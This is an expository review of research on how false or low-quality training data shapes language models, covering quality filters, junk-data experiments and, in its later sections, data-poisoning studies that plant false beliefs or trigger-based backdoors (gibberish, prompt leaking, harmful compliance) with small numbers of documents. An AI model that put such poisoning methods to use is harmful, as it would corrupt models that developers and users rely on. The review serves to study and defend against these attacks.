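Each problem here has only one false answer, so the pairwise test doesn't exaggerate the results. But the figures are shares of pairs, not probabilities. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would rank the false solution higher in every pair once falsehoods were in the majority. The 72% therefore probably reflects the imprecision of a very small model rather than resistance to the false rule.

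Models did better when the errors were random. With two wrong solutions for every correct one, frequency matching would give the correct answer 33% of the time, and models with 86 million parameters gave it 45% of the time. With four wrong solutions, frequency matching would give it 20% of the time, and the models gave it 36% of the time. The other 64% was divided among an average of about eight possible errors, so the correct answer would often still be the most likely one.

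The harm from misinformation therefore depends less on the number of false pages than on how much they agree with each other. Eighty pages that each give a different wrong date for a battle may do little harm, but sixty that give the same wrong date could outweigh forty that are right.

### The limited evidence from Wikipedia

Mathematics has unusually clear rules, so Krestnikov repeated the comparison with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, using software to replace the names in half of the training text. The random version replaced each name with a randomly chosen one of the same type. The coherent version used the same replacement for a name throughout, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo.

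The coherent result was roughly the same in this setting. Models gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in 46% to 49% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference.

The random result can't be interpreted. The original won about 70% of the pairs, which the first version presented as a preference for truth. But a name has thousands of possible replacements, so a model that merely matched frequencies would score close to 100%. The better measure also failed, because even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the original a share of less than 6% for paragraphs with one replaceable name, which had an average of 2,764 false versions.

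One training run used real web text with mathematical problems mixed in, but it has only pairwise scores. So far, therefore, the evidence that models lean towards the truth when errors are random comes only from mathematics.

### How a model can acquire a marker of truth

A network might also learn to track whether the text it is reading is true, if this helps it predict what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that it does help, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, if a page has just called the Moon landing a hoax, a model should predict the rest of the page better by raising the probability that it will also call the Earth flat.

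Their evidence from real text is thin. They used 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had labelled 2.1% of the mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a ship did not sink would count as a "false" mention. The clustering may therefore involve denials rather than errors.

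The training experiments are more informative. Each example consists of a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute, such as France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo. In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that can tell which kind of example it is reading predicts the last attribute better. When there are very many possible attributes, the saving in its average penalty approaches

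−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The reduction in loss is largest, at 0.69, when half of the examples are true. In the main experiment 99% were true and the reduction was only about 0.06, but a single-layer network still learned to distinguish true examples from false ones. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches of training, when it was equally confident in them after a true statement and after a false one. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a marker of truth appeared quite suddenly in the network's internal activity. A simple classifier could then use that activity to separate true from false examples, and the network became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement.

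Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a simplified version of this network does it. The network retrieves the attribute it has memorised for the subject and compares it with the one in the text. The two signals largely cancel out if they match, but both remain if they differ. A later step rescales the combined signals to a fixed overall size, which strengthens the next prediction after a match and weakens it after a mismatch. Small transformers, the type of network used in today's chatbots, went through the same two phases when trained on simple English statements.

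They then tested Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on statements about which language a person speaks. Two false sentences before the question made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely than two true ones did. To see whether an internal marker played a part, the researchers computed the difference between the model's average internal states for true and false statements, then added three times this difference to the model's activity in one layer. The correct answer generally became more likely, even after false sentences, which shows that the marker can change the model's answers.

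The toy examples contain no bad spelling or sensational style, so the network can detect a falsehood only from its content. However, it uses this ability to imitate the source. After a false statement, it becomes less likely to give the correct answer, because more falsehoods followed such statements in its training data.

"Truth" in these experiments also means the attribute that appears most often with a subject. If most pages named Sydney as Australia's capital, the network would memorise Sydney, and a page that correctly named Canberra would trigger the signal for falsehood. The false attributes were random, so no consistent false claim could compete with the true one.

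The marker appeared long after the network had memorised the attributes, and it relies on them for its comparison, so it can't have protected the network while the network was learning them. An established marker might still lead a model to discount new falsehoods, but the experiments didn't test this.

### What is true and what sounds true

A marker learned from ordinary text might track plausibility rather than truth, since the two usually coincide. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) devised a test that separates them in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. The prompt begins with correctly labelled claims that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then judges one of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or one of 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

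They applied the test to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, from two openly documented families: Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. The models switched repeatedly between following what is true and what sounds true, even after training on trillions of tokens.

The clearest figures come from a companion test in which the answers to the example sums run 1, 2, 3 and so on. A model can either continue the sequence or do the next sum. The larger Olmo model got 81% of these sums right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

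Ordinary noise doesn't explain the switching, because scores on ten common benchmarks stayed stable over the same period and a single further training step barely changed the models' behaviour. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general solutions to a task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. They made the model more stable on the sums by choosing its training data, but they didn't try this with the test of truth. Larger models chose the general solution more often across the tests, though they also reverted to the shallow one.

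A model can score low on the truth test even if it has learned the facts, because the labelled examples fit two instructions equally well, "say whether this is true" and "say whether this sounds true". A model that rejects the claim about Mercury may have learned the answer but be following the second instruction. That would also explain how correct answers could vanish and return, which would be odd if the model lacked the facts.

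If a developer showed a model from the pretraining stage a few obvious examples and asked it to screen documents, it might discard surprising truths and keep familiar myths. The results could also depend on which checkpoint the developer picked. Post-training may make finished chatbots more consistent, but these tests covered only models from the pretraining stage.

### From small models to frontier systems

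The largest models in Krestnikov's experiments had about 3 billion parameters and learned only from synthetic mathematics. The nine-point lean towards correct answers changed with the network's size and design, and it depended on a corpus in which exactly half of the solutions were right. A frontier model trained on the web might lean by a different amount, or even towards incorrect answers.

The failure against coherent errors is more likely to generalise, because model size doesn't help when two consistent accounts fit the data equally well and occur equally often. But a false account may not fit a frontier model's training data that well. The false rule that a(b + c) equals ab + c can go uncontradicted in a closed set of 5,000 problems, but on the web it would conflict with working computer programs, engineering calculations and shop receipts.

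Krestnikov tried a small version of this by adding checks against other calculations to the problems with coherent errors. The correct solution's pairwise score rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest models and from 51% to 61% in the largest. The experiment has only pairwise scores, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that connections to outside information can lead a model to favour one of two internally consistent accounts.

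Mathematics is also a favourable case because a model can check a calculation itself. The risk is greater for facts it has to take from its sources. Some of these are linked to many other facts, as Canberra's status as Australia's capital is to embassy addresses, parliamentary records and flight schedules. But a false claim about the side effects of a rarely used drug may contradict almost nothing else in the corpus, and a frontier model could be nearly as vulnerable to it as the small models.

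## Experiments that remove or add low-quality data

Every false solution in Krestnikov's corpora was written as neatly as the true one, so a quality filter could not have separated them. On the web, some falsehoods appear on badly written pages, and developers discard most such pages before training. Researchers have tested the effects of training models without this low-quality text, or with more of it, but they mostly measured something other than truthfulness.

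### From web crawl to training corpus

*GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps used to build FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl. Software first extracts the text from each web page. A blocklist of addresses then removes adult sites, a language classifier keeps pages that look like English, and a set of rules removes pages with too much repetition or other signs of poor text. Another program finds near-duplicates by comparing short fingerprints of each page's wording, but it checks each of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots separately, so copies of an article can survive if they come from different snapshots. The last step applies a few more rules taken from an older corpus called C4.

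To measure how much text such filters leave, Mohri and colleagues applied the filters from a similar pipeline, DCLM, to a random sample of Common Crawl.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with few duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
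| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and several similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also survive duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The English, repetition and stop-word figures each come from applying that filter alone to the whole sample. If the three filters removed pages independently of each other, together they would leave about 6% of the text. RefinedWeb uses all three and others besides, but it leaves 13%, so the filters must often remove the same pages. For example, a page in Thai fails both the English filter and the stop-word filter.

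No step in this pipeline checks pages against known facts. Duplicate removal comes closest to helping, because it reduces the extra weight that a copied falsehood would get in training, but it also reduces the extra weight of copied truths.

### What the classifiers learn to recognise

The quality classifier is the last filter, so its training examples largely determine what counts as "quality". *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, describes a classifier trained on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 bad ones. Half of the good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. The other half are questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its highest-voted answer. The bad examples are random web pages that had already passed the simpler filters.

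The resulting classifier detects helpful explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text and include no encyclopedias or books. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) rebuilt the classifier and found that many pages it gave a 0% probability of being high quality were well written and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality.

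DCLM's classifier uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. If an article of several hundred words names Sydney instead of Canberra as Australia's capital, one word and at most two pairs change, so the score is almost the same. The forum's votes may slightly reflect accuracy, since readers can vote down an answer they know to be wrong, but readers also vote for answers because they are clear and entertaining.

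FineWeb-Edu is a stricter selection from the FineWeb dataset. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and a much smaller classifier learned to predict the grades. Running the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of processing on H100 chips. Keeping only the pages with a predicted grade of 3 or higher left 1.3 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched one trained on almost ten times as much text from a rival corpus.

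This is a large gain in learning academic subjects. But the judge graded educational value, so a lively geography lesson that names the wrong capital might well get a 4. The small classifier has even less information for catching such errors, because it reads at most 512 tokens at a time and has only 110 million parameters in which to store facts.

### Changing the style without changing the claims

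Writers on training data often treat factual errors and poor form as one problem. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), for example, lists factual inaccuracies, grammatical errors and formatting inconsistencies together as examples of low-quality data. Researchers can test which of these a classifier responds to by changing a page's grammar and formatting while keeping its claims.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open language model, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At the threshold of 3, about 6% of pages (about 7% according to the abstract) went from rejected to accepted. For two similar classifiers from Nvidia, the shares were 5% and just over 7%.

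FineWeb-Edu normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text, so another 6% of pages would enlarge it by roughly two thirds. These figures are approximate because automatic rewriting sometimes alters the content. But a faithful rewrite of a page that calls Sydney the capital of Australia repeats the mistake and probably scores higher than the original.

The language model that supplied the grades is partly at fault. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students grade 100 pages by the same criteria, and the students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. The pages were among those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

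Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first released as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, analyse classifiers like DCLM's that compare reference documents with ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier of this type gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of drawing x from the reference collection and from the web. Suppose physics tutorials make up 3% of the reference collection and 1% of the web. They score 0.75. If recipes make up 10% of both, they score only 0.5, although they are much more common in the reference collection. A high score therefore depends on being unlike the rest of the web as well as on resembling the reference documents.

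Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered to different degrees. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the reference documents themselves.

They also propose a test of whether a scale actually measures quality. If it does, a model trained on cleaner text should predict dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the tokens in some documents. It failed for text sorted by classifier score, so they conclude that such scores mainly reflect similarity of style or subject.

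Neither study checked whether the selected pages were true. The most direct evidence still comes from Gururangan and colleagues, whose copy of GPT-3's filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets. FineWeb-Edu's classifier may do somewhat better, since a 70-billion-parameter judge could detect some errors and lower the page's score, but these papers don't test that.

### When unfiltered text wins

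Filtering also removes useful information. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, released in May 2026, Mohri and colleagues asked when that loss outweighs the benefit. They drew 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made the five filtered versions in the table above, and trained separate models on each. Across the study, the models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers allowed many passes over the same text because they wanted the best result each dataset could give, regardless of compute. They judged the models mainly by how well they predicted three collections of cleaner text.

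The smallest model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, so the researchers repeated it with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text. The unfiltered sample still gave better results.

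They then added two types of junk. The first was random strings of letters in the shape of words, which larger models nearly ignored. The second was additional web pages with their words in random order. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the sample plus shuffled pages than on the sample alone, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Even in that case, the model was still improving when training stopped.

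Shuffled text still contains information, because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear on the same page. A large model can also learn odd text separately from normal text, as the paper's linear model suggests. But it needs a cue to tell them apart. The advantage from shuffled pages disappeared for the first token of a document, where no earlier text shows which type of document it is.

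Unfiltered text also needs far more computation to outperform filtered text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten over one of 10 billion. Extrapolating from such results to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, which they cite a forecast as putting at 10²⁹ by 2030. Their estimate assumes the trend holds across a 24,000-fold increase in dataset size, and it doesn't cover stricter filters such as DCLM-Baseline. They expect filtering to remain important while computation is scarce.

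These results don't extend to false content that looks high-quality, but the paper argues that such content is rare. Besides its counts for medical genetics and world religions, it reports an average of 2.03 supporting and 0.14 refuting pages per exam question in astronomy, and 2.67 and 0.17 in college biology. Supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by roughly fifteen to one in both subjects, so a model that merely matched frequencies would seldom give the wrong answer.

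But the main experiments would not have revealed a rise in misinformation, because neither the prediction scores nor the three accompanying benchmarks target common misconceptions. A model can predict text better overall while repeating a few more myths.

### "Brain rot" in finished models

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found that junk did much more damage. They gave four finished chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, continual pretraining (further training on the same prediction task) on posts from Twitter (now X).

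The experiment used two definitions of junk. The first was based on engagement and length. Junk posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had none of these. The second was based on content, as classified by GPT-4o-mini, and junk included conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait. The engagement version used about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. All the models then received the same brief instruction training.

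The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, when the model reasoned step by step. It scored 77.2% without any of the Twitter training.

| Share of junk | Junk chosen by engagement | Junk chosen by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

The posts chosen by content, which included the conspiracy theories, did no visible harm here until they made up the entire training set. The short, popular posts did more harm as their share grew. After training on only these, the model skipped its reasoning altogether in 84% of its wrong answers. More instruction training repaired some of the damage, but even the best attempt left the model 17.3 percentage points below its original score.

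These results conflict less with those of Mohri and colleagues than the paper's alarming title suggests. With 20% junk, Llama scored less than one point below the control group. The steep losses came when junk made up most or all of the text used to train a finished model further, whereas Mohri and colleagues mixed junk into training from the start and kept at least a tenth of the text normal. The two studies also measured different things. A model trained only on very short posts may learn to give short answers and so do worse on problems that need several steps, even if it still predicts the text of an encyclopedia article well.

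Length can't be the whole explanation, though. When Xing and colleagues chose junk by popularity alone, the gap between junk and control was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 when they chose it by length alone. DCLM's classifier, by contrast, takes the most popular answers on a Reddit forum as examples of good writing, so popularity seems to indicate different things on different sites.

The experiments don't show that junk makes a model believe falsehoods. Some of the posts promoted conspiracy theories, but none of the tests covered those theories.

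### Toxic text and later correction

Some bad text may be useful. *Pretrainer’s Guide to Training Data*, an earlier study that trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, suggested that removing toxic text reduces the risk of toxic output but also lowers scores on standard benchmarks.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest that a model can suppress toxicity more easily if it has a clear internal representation of toxicity. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on C4, a fairly clean web corpus, mixed with text from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% of the total. With more 4chan text, simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from the model's internal activity.

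They then corrected the models by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The figures are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on a set of prompts called ToxiGen.

| Correction | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

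The model trained with toxic data was worse than the other model before steering but better after it. Weak steering slightly reduced both models' general ability, by about the same amount, but strong steering reduced the 4chan model's ability more. The benefit of steering was greatest with 10% toxic data and shrank with larger shares. Li and colleagues advise developers to experiment to find the best amount for their own models.

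Training on misinformation might help a model recognise the style of conspiracy writing, which has its own vocabulary and tone, but it is less likely to help with a particular false claim. A model can stop being abusive by avoiding one kind of language, whereas a model that has learned the wrong capital of Australia needs to learn the right one.

### Why a dangerous subject is easier to filter out than a false claim

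Filters can keep some knowledge out of a model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a classifier removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models trained on the remaining text answered 30.8% of related multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 33.7% without the filter. Random guessing gives 25%, so the filter reduced accuracy above chance by a third. The models' general abilities did not drop significantly.

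O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, got a stronger result for biology with a simpler filter. They compiled a list of suspicious terms, about 6,000 according to EleutherAI's accompanying post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the remaining documents scored at chance level on questions about the filtered material when they had to rate answers that weren't presented as a list of options. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, they still did worse on it than a model trained on unfiltered data.

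O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this works better than filtering out toxic text, which gives mixed results, because a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere, whereas precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents. By this reasoning, filtering should also be able to remove a false claim about a rare drug, because few pages contain it.

The difficulty is finding those pages. A list of words catches most text on a dangerous subject because the subject has its own vocabulary, but a false claim uses much the same words as the true claim it contradicts and the articles that debunk it. A filter that removed pages with "Sydney" near "capital of Australia" would delete both travel features that make the mistake and fact-checks that correct it.

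A topic filter can also be imprecise. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, and losing many harmless pages hardly mattered because the goal was to keep the model ignorant of the topic. A misinformation filter has to leave the model with the right answer. If it deletes everything about Australia's capital, the model learns neither the myth nor that the capital is Canberra.

False claims could still reach a model through retrieval even if the filter were perfect. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it and did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

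### Language models as curators of their own training data

A capable language model might recognise falsehoods even if classifiers that need little compute can't. In June 2025 Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, wrote on X that the company would use the next version of its chatbot, Grok, to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, filling gaps and deleting errors, and would then retrain the model on the result.

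Having a large model judge every document is expensive. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Google, in which the model judges only a sample. The method arranges documents in a tree so that similar ones share a branch, and a language model judges a random sample from each branch. If nearly all of the sample is good, the method keeps the entire branch, and if nearly all of it is bad, it discards the branch. Otherwise it splits the branch and repeats the process on the smaller ones. The paper proves that the method needs few judgements if the documents fall into a small number of branches that are almost entirely good or bad.

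That assumption is plausible for educational value, which the researchers asked about, and their filter improved average results on eight benchmarks. It is less plausible for truth. Pages that name Canberra as Australia's capital and pages that name Sydney have the same subject and nearly the same wording, so they would end up in the same branch. To separate them, the method would have to keep splitting until the language model had read almost every page.

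A faithful rewrite also preserves false claims but gives them the tidy style of an encyclopedia. This raises their quality scores and removes the cues that might have helped the next model tell good sources from bad. A rewrite that corrects the claims avoids this problem, but it can only be as accurate as the rewriting model's knowledge.

Critics can therefore object that the plan is circular, because the curator learned from the same flawed text it is supposed to correct. If it agrees with the majority of pages, it would remove errors that appear in a minority of them and entrench errors that appear in most. Suppose 60% of the relevant pages name Sydney as Australia's capital and the model has come to agree with them. It deletes the Canberra pages as errors, and its successor trains only on pages that name Sydney. If 70% of the pages name Canberra instead, the same procedure removes the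 myth.

If the majority is usually right, as the page counts from Mohri and colleagues suggest for textbook science, a curator might well correct far more errors than it entrenches. But the errors it entrenches would be the popular ones that people most want a model to resist.

A better reply is that the curator can use more than its pretraining. Post-training has probably helped today's chatbots reject the myths in TruthfulQA, so they could catch some myths that their own training text favoured. They can also recalculate a sum or look up a parliamentary record. This answers the objection wherever a reliable outside check exists. For disputed political claims, the problem remains because the curator depends on whoever supplies the corrections, which in xAI's case would be the company itself.

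Nait Saada and colleagues provide some evidence that a filter can improve on its own output. They filtered web text, used the result as the reference collection for a second classifier, and filtered again. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8% on benchmark questions, against 50.1% for one trained on the first. But a higher benchmark score doesn't show that repeated filtering would remove a widespread myth, since the second classifier still learned to recognise a kind of text.

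A separate model could also do the checking. When Xing and colleagues asked their damaged Llama model to criticise and redo its own answers, it made even more mistakes. It improved over several rounds when the criticism came from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model that hadn't been trained on the junk data. This supports using a separate model, though the improvement was in reasoning about science questions. Models from different companies train on much of the same web, so a second model may well share the first one's misconceptions.

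A classifier that does well on test documents can still fail on real web pages. In Anthropic's weapons experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier on synthetic test documents. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed documents and false alarms, was 0.96 out of 1. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second stage to their filter, the trained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than it had with no filter. They suspect that the synthetic documents differed too much from real ones. Low-quality data is even harder to detect when someone has deliberately disguised it. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that harmful training data can pass a safety screen.

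## Experiments that add known falsehoods to training

Some researchers add known falsehoods to a model's training data and then question the model about them. This directly tests whether the model has learned a particular false claim, which experiments with junk text rarely do. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone deliberately adds falsehoods to change what a model learns. The dose is the number or share of false documents or statements.

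### An early result that suggested robustness

In *Bag of Lies*, Gevers and Daelemans (2024) concluded that added misinformation did no harm. They worked with BERT, an older Google language model whose training data predates the Covid-19 pandemic. They used GPT-4 to rewrite excerpts from academic papers about Covid to make them false. They continued BERT's pretraining on up to 10,000 of these texts, then trained it on labelled examples to classify claims about Covid as supported or refuted. BERT scored 61.8 out of 100 with no added text, 60.7 after training on the original papers and 63.9 after training on the false versions.

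This test could hardly have revealed any harm. The true texts didn't raise the score, so it apparently didn't depend on the facts in them, and false facts had no obvious way to lower it. False texts with their words in random order gave 64.0, although shuffling destroys most claims. Accurate paraphrases by GPT-4 gave 64.3, which suggests that BERT benefited from GPT-4's plain wording, whether the text was true or false. The labelled examples may also have masked any falsehoods the model had learned. Gevers and Daelemans concede that the model may not have retained the added text at all.

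### False claims in pretraining

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The corrupted models still performed normally on tests, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

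In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of material planted in pretraining data last through post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted for one of four aims. Three of the aims used a trigger, a special string in the prompt that was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt or comply with harmful requests.

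The fourth aim was to change the model's beliefs, which required no trigger. The planted documents were conversations in which an assistant always favoured one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were about products and fifty were about facts. In the factual comparisons, the assistant always gave the wrong answer, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

The researchers then post-trained the models on example answers and human preferences. The poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, including on reworded questions. One generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The gibberish and prompt-repeating also persisted. The models did not comply with harmful requests, but only because they had never properly learned to do so before post-training.

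The post-training used general helpfulness and safety data, which presumably contained few corrections of these claims. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a falsehood would survive if raters targeted it, as they may have done with the myths in TruthfulQA, though raters can't target a claim that nobody has noticed.

Zhang and colleagues expect most quality filters to miss their false comparisons, but they did not test any filters. They found that poisoning 0.001% of the training data was enough for a lasting effect, but they tested that amount only with an attack that makes the model output gibberish after a trigger.

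### Why a constant number of documents can plant a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured the dose in documents instead of percentages. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Adding 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but adding 100 did not. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

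The trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so almost every example of it in the corpus comes from the poisoned documents, and adding clean text doesn't contradict them. A false belief is usually contradicted by other text in the corpus, and the amount of that text grows as the corpus does. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 250 web pages can make any model believe anything.

Suppose a small corpus has 1,000 pages that name Canberra as Australia's capital, and somebody adds 250 that name Sydney. False pages then make up 20% of the pages that name the capital. In a corpus 20 times larger, with about 20,000 Canberra pages, the same 250 false pages would make up about 1%.

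On obscure subjects, false pages can outnumber accurate ones even in a large corpus. If the small corpus has 10 accurate pages on a rare drug's side effects and the large one has 200, adding 250 false pages to each would make 96% of the pages on that topic false in the small corpus and 56% in the large one.

Souly and colleagues did not test beliefs or check whether the gibberish would persist after realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

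### How answers change as the false share rises

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly varied how much of the training text was false. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The passages came in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts.

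When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% when 50% were false, and exceeded 55% when 90% or more were. It peaked at about 64% in the largest model, and larger models were no more resistant in this experiment.

About 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither the true nor the false option. If we exclude 30% of answers for this reason, false answers make up roughly 10% of the rest at the lowest dose, a little over 40% at the middle dose and 80% to 90% at the highest. These shares are close to the share of false passages in training, as expected under frequency matching. All the models had learned the correct facts in their original pretraining, but this gave them little visible protection.

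The change was also abrupt. When every passage was false, the models' preferences began to shift visibly after about 1,000 training steps of four passages each, or fewer than 80 passages per fact. Early in this process, a model could justify a wrong atomic number for helium by saying that helium has four protons. With more training, such explanations turned into repetitive loops, so some of the effect at high doses reflects general damage to the model.

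TruthfulQA would not have exposed the problem, because it tests common myths and has no questions about hockey pucks or atomic numbers. Scores on it and on a test of helpful and harmless answers did not change significantly in six of eight comparisons.

### Which falsehoods a model holds firmly

A model might repeat a planted claim without internalising it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false facts, most planted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a model already trained for chat. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, set in a world where the fact is true, and trained the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

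One planted falsehood was that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and they had Claude argue against the baking claim over four rounds of conversation.

Most of the planted facts passed these tests. The model used them in tasks that didn't mention them, and it often tried to persuade Claude that they were true. In a second model, Qwen3 32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. It sometimes described 350°F as the common advice but still recommended 450°F.

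Models resisted implausible claims more. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. In general, the less probability a model assigned to a false answer before training, the less firmly it held that answer afterwards. But training on more documents helped to establish even the most implausible claims. False beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.

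This resistance comes from what the model has already learned about the subject. The quality of the source had little effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the claims came from famous institutions, invented ones or no particular source, and found no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief in the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

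Another experiment started with sloppy documents, some with unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more realistic helped the model learn the false fact much less than making them state it clearly and consistently. A 70-billion-parameter chat model could presumably spot an unfilled placeholder if asked to review the page, but that ability did little to reduce what it learned from such pages in training.

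However, all the documents about a given fact supported the same false claim. The experiments don't show what would happen if careful sources contradicted careless ones, which would make it useful for the model to tell them apart.

### When direct answers and decisions disagree

Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) found a much wider gap between a model's statements about a planted fact and its use of that fact. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. They compared each model with a control trained on the same sentences in the same order, but with the true capitals.

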